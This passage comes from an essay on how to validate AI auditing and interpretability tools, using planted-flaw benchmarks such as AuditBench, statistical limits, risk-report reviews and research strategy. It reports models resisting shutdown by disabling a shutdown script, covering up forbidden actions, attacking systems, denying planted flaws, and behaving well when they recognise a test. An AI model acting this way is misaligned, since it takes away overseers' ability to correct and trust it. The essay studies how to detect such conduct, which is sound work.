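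An AI agent running on GPT-5 used these results to guess what each model had been trained to do. A grader scored the guesses from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally required identifying the broad topic or aim, and higher scores required details.

| What the agent had | Score of at least 2 | Score of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
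| 50 prompts to the models | 39% | 1% |

The 91% overstates how well the agent did, since an agent could score a 2 by noticing that a model had been trained on a lot of text about cakes, without finding any of the false facts. Still, the agent recognised the subject of the training from a few tokens of irrelevant text, which should worry anyone who uses such models to compare auditing tools.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every training document shares a topic, so a model can reduce its error by always favoring that topic in its predictions. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along $\bar\delta_j$ with its value from the original model. Predictions on the training documents got worse in all three models they tried. In two of the three, predictions on ordinary text improved, as they would if the model had learned to favor the topic everywhere.

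General chat training, on many kinds of conversation, left few traces or none, and training on a broader field such as medicine left weaker traces than narrow training did. For ten of the models, the researchers also compared the finished model with a version from before its chat training. That difference included everything the model had learned in order to become an assistant, but the agent did about as well as before, so the effects of the narrow training still dominated.

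This is strong evidence that many planted flaws leave artificial clues, but only indirect evidence about natural flaws, because becoming an assistant isn't a flaw. A direct comparison would need natural flaws already confirmed by other means. Two earlier results point the same way. In the trojan study, triggers that occurred naturally in photographs worked much less often than patches. The adapter that makes models describe their own behaviour was worse at reporting behaviours already present in the base model.

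Planting can also make a flaw harder to find. AuditBench trained its models to deny their planted flaws, whereas a model that learned to flatter users in ordinary training may have no tendency to hide it. Training on narrow documents inflates the scores of tools that compare activations before and after training, while training against confessions unfairly lowers the scores of tools that rely on asking the model questions. Either effect could change which tool scores highest, so an auditor can't correct for them by lowering every tool's score.

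Mixing unrelated text into the training data removes most of the traces. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about false facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary ones. Adding only 4,000 weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 the agent's average score no longer rose above 2 in any setting. But the model may also learn the flaw less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first 4,000 ordinary documents removed the traces but also weakened the model's belief in the false facts. If a tool fails, testers then have to check whether it failed because the traces were gone or because the flaw was weaker.

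### Fourteen flaws are a small sample

AuditBench has 14 behaviours. Imagine a tool that finds all 14, and suppose that it would miss a share $m$ of all the behaviours the testers might have chosen. If they chose at random, the probability of a perfect result is $(1-m)^{14}$. To find the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, we set the probability to 5%:

$$(1-m)^{14} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/14} \approx 0.19$$

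If the tool finds all 14 planted behaviours, it could still miss up to 19% of behaviours from the same population, at 95% confidence. If it misses one of the 14, that limit rises to about 30%. Getting a lower limit requires testing many more behaviours.

| Behaviours tested, all found | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

AuditBench's 56 models include four versions of each of 14 behaviours, and a tool that can't detect, say, a bias towards Russia may well miss it in all four. Entering 56 in the formula, which gives a limit of about 5%, would therefore probably overstate the evidence. Running more audits on the same models gives a better estimate of how often the tool finds these 14 behaviours, but no information about a fifteenth.

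Palumbo and colleagues could put a very low upper limit on the error of their parsing step because they were sampling formulas, which a computer can generate by the thousand. Nobody has a comparable supply of planted flaws. Automation makes them easier to produce, and researchers have already made hundreds of models with different planted behaviours to train tools on. A benchmark of that size would reduce the sampling error to an acceptable level.

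It wouldn't make the sample representative, though. The calculation assumes that the testers drew the behaviours at random from the population an auditor cares about, but they picked behaviours that they could think of, describe and train into a model. If real training produces faults of another kind, the 19% limit doesn't apply to them, and neither would a limit of 1%. A proof of completeness doesn't rely on a sample, but it also doesn't show whether the tool will find the fault, which is what the auditor wants to know.

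### Tuning to the benchmark

The calculation also assumes that the developers fixed the tool before the test. Usually they try several versions and report the best one. Suppose they make 20 versions, each with a true success rate of 50%. A single version has a 9% chance of finding at least 10 of the 14 behaviours. If the versions' results are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one of them does so. The developers would then report a success rate of 71% or more for a tool whose true rate is 50%. The real effect should be smaller, because versions of one tool tend to succeed on the same behaviours, but it can occur without any dishonesty.

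Testing the chosen version on new flaws removes this error. The image-classifier competition's organisers did something similar when they kept four trojans secret. But a secret test loses much of its value once the answers are public. If the investigator is a language model, it may have been trained on the benchmark's paper and be able to reproduce the list of behaviours.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes a related problem with the models themselves. AI companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game those benchmarks. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can judge it and competitors can repeat the work. This would make excessive tuning easier to detect, but it would also give later developers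 more to tune to, so testers would need a steady supply of new flaws.

Developers can also tune their methods to satisfy axioms. If a heatmap's scores total 0.60 when they should total 0.90, a developer can satisfy the completeness axiom by adding 0.30 to a pixel in the corner, which makes the heatmap no better. The other axioms would probably exclude this trick, but a developer can also choose which axioms to advertise after designing the method. Tuning can't make a theorem false, but a benchmark score may stop predicting anything once enough people have optimised for it.

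### One proxy for another

Even a large, fresh and representative set of planted flaws would leave open whether the task measures the right thing. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, faced this problem when they tried to measure how well people understand a model that generates data. Such a model turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image or a curve. In one of their examples, the curve is

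$$x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3 \sin(z_4 t + z_5),$$

so each number has a clear meaning, such as the slope of the line or the height of the wave. In a less interpretable model, every number changes several of these properties at once.

In the reconstruction task, participants adjusted the numbers until their curve was close enough to a target curve. The researchers expected people to do this faster and more reliably when they understood what the numbers meant. For comparison, they used a more conventional task, in which people guessed the value of one hidden number from examples. The researchers already knew which models had meaningful numbers, so they could check which task separated those models from the tangled ones. The reconstruction task separated them much more reliably than the guessing task.

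Other researchers had validated such tasks by checking whether results on them predict performance on a later, more realistic task. Ross and colleagues object that someone can do well on the later task without understanding the model. They add that researchers seldom have access to the task that motivates their work, so the later task is also a proxy, and the study can show only that "one proxy predicts another".

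The first part of this objection matters less to an auditor, who would gladly accept a tool that found faults without giving anyone much understanding. The second part matters a great deal. Suppose tools' scores on planted flaws have a correlation of 0.7 with their scores on a more realistic test, and those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with success on real faults. Both links look strong. But the correlation between the first and the last can lie anywhere in the range

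$$0.7 \times 0.7 \pm \sqrt{(1 - 0.7^2)(1 - 0.7^2)} = 0.49 \pm 0.51,$$

which runs from −0.02 to 1. In the worst case, the scores on planted flaws are useless for choosing a tool, even though each proxy predicts the next one well.

Ross and colleagues' own solution is to compare models whose interpretability they know in advance, so they too rely on a planted answer. This works because a sine wave has an agreed description, but there is none for what a large language model is doing, so their approach doesn't solve the problem for auditors.

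### Constructed models as a guide to future ones

Some researchers think planted flaws are the better proxy anyway, because the systems they worry about don't exist yet and any test on a current model is a stand-in. They can study a natural problem in a current model, or build a model with the properties they expect later systems to have. Future systems may be expensive to test, aware of their situation and intent on deceiving their overseers, and today's natural problems mostly don't involve this combination.

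Prefilling, for example, can expose hidden behaviour in current models, perhaps because they don't check for it. A more capable model might notice that it didn't write the first words of its answer. Researchers could imitate this by teaching a current model about prefilling and seeing whether the method still works. If it doesn't, white-box tools might outperform it, and a test on ordinary current models would then have given the wrong ranking.

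Critics accept constructed models for narrow experiments like this one, where the researchers know which property they are adding and why. They doubt that general exploration of such a model will produce discoveries that apply to other models. When a problem already occurs naturally in a current model, as it did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests, they prefer to study the natural case because it is more realistic.

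Both positions seem reasonable to me, and they differ less than they first appear to. The argument for constructed models depends on guessing correctly what future systems will be like, and it doesn't justify leaving accidental clues in those models. A model trained on documents about prefilling is a poor stand-in for a future system if its activations are full of content from those documents.

### What audits have been able to establish

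Companies now rely on this kind of evidence when they decide whether a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models' behaviour is very unlikely to be pervaded by severe misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way the current models were trained, and an alignment assessment of those models. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

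How much a clean assessment lowers the chance that a model is severely misaligned depends on the assessment's sensitivity, the share of misaligned models it would flag. Suppose the chance starts at 5% and the assessment always clears sound models. Finding all 14 planted flaws in a test can guarantee a sensitivity of at most 81% at 95% confidence. With that sensitivity, a clean assessment lowers the chance to about 1%. With a sensitivity of 50%, the chance falls only to 2.6%. If misaligned models recognise the test and behave well, the sensitivity could be close to zero, and the chance would stay near 5%.

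METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and obtained additional non-public evidence for the review. METR (2026) also reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results.

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's August report by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident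 that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not repeat any of the tests. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their verdict covers the whole argument, of which auditing tools are only one part, so it doesn't show that any particular tool failed. Still, two years of auditing games and planted flaws had not persuaded these reviewers that an audit could rule out misalignment. As models improve, their limited capabilities will become a weaker reason for reassurance, and the argument will depend more on how sensitive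 the audits are.

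## Whether requirements or tasks should guide the building of new tools

More sensitive audits will probably need better tools. Tool builders must choose what to work on long before they have anything to test, and a method that works well for judging finished tools may not help much in inventing new ones. Builders could start from a task, from a definition of what the tool should provide, or from curiosity about how networks work.

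### Starting from a task

Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends starting from a task, partly because of its disappointing experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Nanda, Engels and colleagues advise researchers to name a real goal, which they call a "North Star", and then choose a proxy task for it. Success on the proxy task should make researchers more confident that they have moved towards the goal. The team rejects lower reconstruction error as a target because it sees no clear goal that a lower error would serve.

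For example, if the goal is to find out how well aligned future models are, the proxy task might be to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it is being tested. This could be a bad proxy, because the model may be recognising fictional scenarios in general, and a method that suppresses this recognition might not help with a realistic test.

The team also warns against optimising too hard for any one task. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically.

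Once researchers have a task, the team wants them to try the simplest methods first, including black-box ones. Its example is a study of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that the machine would shut down before it could finish. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about which mattered more, finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they never looked at its activations.

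That answer was convincing for Gemini and took little work to reach, but it may not hold for other models. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The method also needs a chain of thought that reveals the confusion, and newer models write down less of their reasoning.

The programme lets researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, and the team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising. The researcher then looks for a task that the new insight helps with, even one nobody had thought of at the start. Correctly predicting how some intervention will change the model's behaviour is enough. If the researcher finds no task, the team would allow one extension.

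### Starting from definitions

In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) criticize researchers for producing methods before settling what the methods are for. They want work on methods to continue, but they want researchers to give priority to specifying what an explanation should achieve, who will use it and which properties it needs.

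To support this, they had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences.

| What the paper claims to do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method | 77% |
| Show or discuss a concrete practical effect, such as debugging | 76% |
| Test faithfulness | 56% |
| Propose a new evaluation metric | 17% |
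| Define its objective formally | 11% |
| Include a user study | 11% |

The smallest figures are the least certain. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. If 12% of all answers are wrong, mistakes alone could produce a figure of 11%, although the error rate for those two questions may be much lower. A 12% error rate could not explain the gap between 77% and 11%.

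The sample also doesn't fully match the argument. The position paper is about tools that explain existing models, but only about a quarter of the sampled papers claimed to focus on explaining black-box models. About half focused on models designed to be interpretable from the start.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Respondents could give several reasons for choosing a method. Eighteen had chosen one because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and only ten because rigorous research supported it. To check the results, 15 compared the explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility more than faithfulness. Four ran user studies, and eight either didn't check faithfulness or assumed it.

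Even so, 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped at least moderately. People with good experiences may have been more willing to answer, and earlier research found that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. But the methods may also help people informally, such as by giving them ideas about what to check next, without any formal definition.

A natural objection is that deep learning grew from methods that worked before anyone had a theory of them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that everyone could see deep learning's predictions improving on shared benchmarks. Explanation research has no such clear signal of progress, so they expect more methods to add to the confusion.

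This reply supports task tests at least as much as definitions, since a good task would supply the missing signal. The paper calls for task-based evaluation that measures whether explanations improve people's performance at a specific job, and its checklist for authors lists "axiomatic claims with no evidence" as a fault. Its disagreement with the DeepMind team is therefore fairly narrow. Moshkovitz and colleagues want a precise statement of the objective and the intended user, while the DeepMind team will accept a loosely stated goal if the task gives good feedback.

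### Starting from curiosity

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objects to choosing research for its foreseeable use. Ngo thinks many important contributions come from open-ended curiosity, and that it is almost impossible to predict how the greatest breakthroughs will matter. Newton could not have planned his work around the later uses of mechanics. Someone who considers only projects expected to be useful within ten years would never start such work.

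The DeepMind team concedes that this might be right. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do, and they think some of the field should do it. But they believe researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, so the next person deciding what to work on should probably be more pragmatic. They add that recognizing a great idea is harder than persevering with one.

Newton is weak evidence for Ngo's advice, because we remember the people whose curiosity led to discoveries and not the ones who spent their careers on ideas that failed. His example does show that a strict two-week limit would sometimes stop valuable work. How often it would do so depends on how early a good idea shows promise, which nobody has measured for interpretability.

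Another argument for understanding is reliability. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares a safety method that works for unknown reasons to software that someone fixed by switching settings at random. The fix may stop working at any time, and its author won't know which changes would break it. Task tests have this weakness, because a tool can pass for reasons that hold only for the tested models. An auditor who knew why the tool passed could judge whether those reasons apply to a new model.

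Basic research can also change which tools seem worth building. Researchers took up SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them.

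In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this was a misreading of InceptionV1, one of the field's standard examples. Cammarata attributes the misreading to flaws in the network's architecture and weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% of them are after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

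If this holds for networks in general, many researchers have spent years improving tools for a problem that hardly existed. But Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, and a neuron that is easy to interpret may still not help anyone find a fault. A task test could have raised the same doubt about SAEs, but only if the testers had included plain neurons in the comparison.

### Tasks as a final check

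Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, relied on tasks less than the DeepMind team advises. As Nanda and colleagues describe it, the team would pick an interesting behaviour and try features, steering and any other available method until it understood the behaviour. Lindsey found tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and was wary of focusing on them too much. The DeepMind team considers this group unusually good at exploration and doubts that most researchers could safely copy its approach.

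Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities. For years it mainly aimed to explain networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components work together. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team now focuses on research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going better.

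Part of the reason is that Anthropic has more incidents to explain. Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, but its written reasoning may not show this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

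An investigation like this has no known answer to check against, so investigators need to know beforehand how far they can trust their tools. This makes it more important to test the tools on cases with known answers, even for a team that doesn't use those tests to guide its daily work.

The new priorities don't contradict Lindsey's earlier view. A team can choose a problem because it is urgent, explore it freely, and use a task only to check the result. The team also continues its basic research on how models think and generalise. Two leading teams have now moved away from complete explanation, which is some evidence that it was harder than they had hoped. But both work at companies that release new models every few months, which would push them towards short-term work even if the longer project were going well.

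In the blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh thinks this kind of compromise can fail in two ways. Researchers do the extra work of dealing with a model's internals, but they have to compete with black-box methods that don't require it. The projects that survive are the ones that improve a metric, whether or not anyone learns something about the model.

Yogesh's example is Anthropic's tool for describing activations in words. Anthropic acknowledges that users can't tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the describing model might infer things the activation doesn't contain. The tool therefore explains little about how the audited model works, and it may mislead someone who uses it as a monitor.

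Yogesh is right that the tool isn't an explanation of a mechanism, but how much an invented description matters depends on the job. An auditor can treat the description as a lead and check it by other means, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6. A monitor that has to raise an alarm immediately has less chance to check. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this type, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

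### Deriving the requirements from the task

One way to combine the two approaches is to let the task determine the requirements. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest, for example, that a regulator's audit may need explanations that stay stable under small changes, while someone debugging a model interactively may care more about speed.

Their best example is the counterfactual explanation, which tells people the smallest change that would have altered a decision. A rejected loan applicant needs a change that is large enough to get the loan, possible to make, and as easy as it can be. Written formally, the tool should find the altered application $x'$ that solves

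$$\min_{x' \in A} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x') \ge \tau,$$

where $x$ is the original application, $d$ measures how hard the change is, $A$ contains the applications that this person could realistically submit, $F$ is the model's score and $\tau$ is the score needed for approval.

Suppose the applicant scores 0.45 and needs 0.50. Each extra £1,000 of income would add 0.01, and each credit card paid off would add 0.03. The applicant could earn £5,000 more or pay off two cards, and $d$ determines which counts as easier. Being ten years older might also be enough, and that explanation would be faithful, but $A$ excludes it because nobody can act on it.

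Each part of the formula comes from something the applicant needs. It leaves out completeness because the applicant has no use for scores that add up to a total. The lender can confirm the advice by running the model once on $x'$. NASH is a similar repair for data selection.

Requirements are harder to derive for an auditor. An engineer who suspects the hospital tag can already test for it directly by adding it to some X-rays. If the engineer suspects nothing, the requirement has to cover every cue that an auditor would object to, and nobody can list them all. Deriving requirements therefore works best for narrow jobs that people can describe completely, not for finding unknown faults.

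### Validating a cheap metric against a task

Moshkovitz and colleagues also propose "task-grounded objective evaluation", in which researchers first show that an automatic metric predicts how well people do a particular job with a tool. They can then use the metric as a cheap substitute for some experiments with people. Under this approach, the idea that a property such as stability or sparsity will help is only a hypothesis, and researchers have to test it separately for each task.

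Suppose a developer has eight attribution methods for the bone-age classifiers. The metric is how far a classifier's output falls, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the pixels that a heatmap marks as important are hidden. The task is to use heatmaps to accept or reject classifiers, half of them flawed and half normal. People make 1,000 decisions with each method. All the numbers here are invented.

| Method | Metric | Correct decisions |
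|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 52% |
| B | 0.45 | 55% |
| C | 0.50 | 54% |
| D | 0.55 | 59% |
| E | 0.80 | 74% |
| F | 0.85 | 71% |
| G | 0.90 | 72% |
| H | 0.95 | 67% |

Write $m_k$ for the metric and $t_k$ for the task score of method $k$, with bars for the averages. The developer has to measure the correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_k (m_k - \bar m)(t_k - \bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (m_k - \bar m)^2 \, \sum_k (t_k - \bar t)^2}}.$$

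For these eight methods, $r$ is 0.92, but nearly all of that correlation comes from the gap between the four crude methods and the four refined ones. Among the refined methods (E, F, G and H), $r$ is −0.88, so the high overall correlation is not a good reason to stop running user studies. A developer who chose by the metric would pick H and lose seven percentage points compared with E, a difference too large to attribute to chance with 1,000 decisions per method.

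Four methods are too few to show that refined methods with higher scores are generally worse, but they are enough to show that the overall correlation is the wrong figure for choosing among them. A developer can use the metric to discard crude methods, but choosing among good ones requires measuring the correlation within that group or running the user study on the remaining candidates.

The correlation may also change once developers start optimising for the metric. A method that learns to mark whichever pixels disrupt the classifier most would score well even if its heatmaps meant nothing to a person. The developer should therefore repeat the user study periodically with the newest methods. Even then, the metric will be a poor guide if the study's task is poorly chosen.

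AuditBench comes close to running this comparison in practice. It reports a tool-to-agent gap, so a developer could not safely have replaced the full audits with the quick tests.

Anthropic's tool for describing activations is a more hopeful example. Its training rewards only accurate reconstruction, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested. For instance, the descriptions came to reveal more about a user's occupation or gender when the context contained clues.

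This shows that reconstruction and informativeness can improve together, but almost anything that improves during training will correlate with reconstruction. A developer choosing between two finished versions needs to know whether the one that reconstructs better also helps auditors more. To find out, researchers could train eight versions that differ in reconstruction and run a full set of audits with each. At AuditBench's rate of 896 audits per tool, that would take 7,168 audits, but developers might then be able to skip many later ones.
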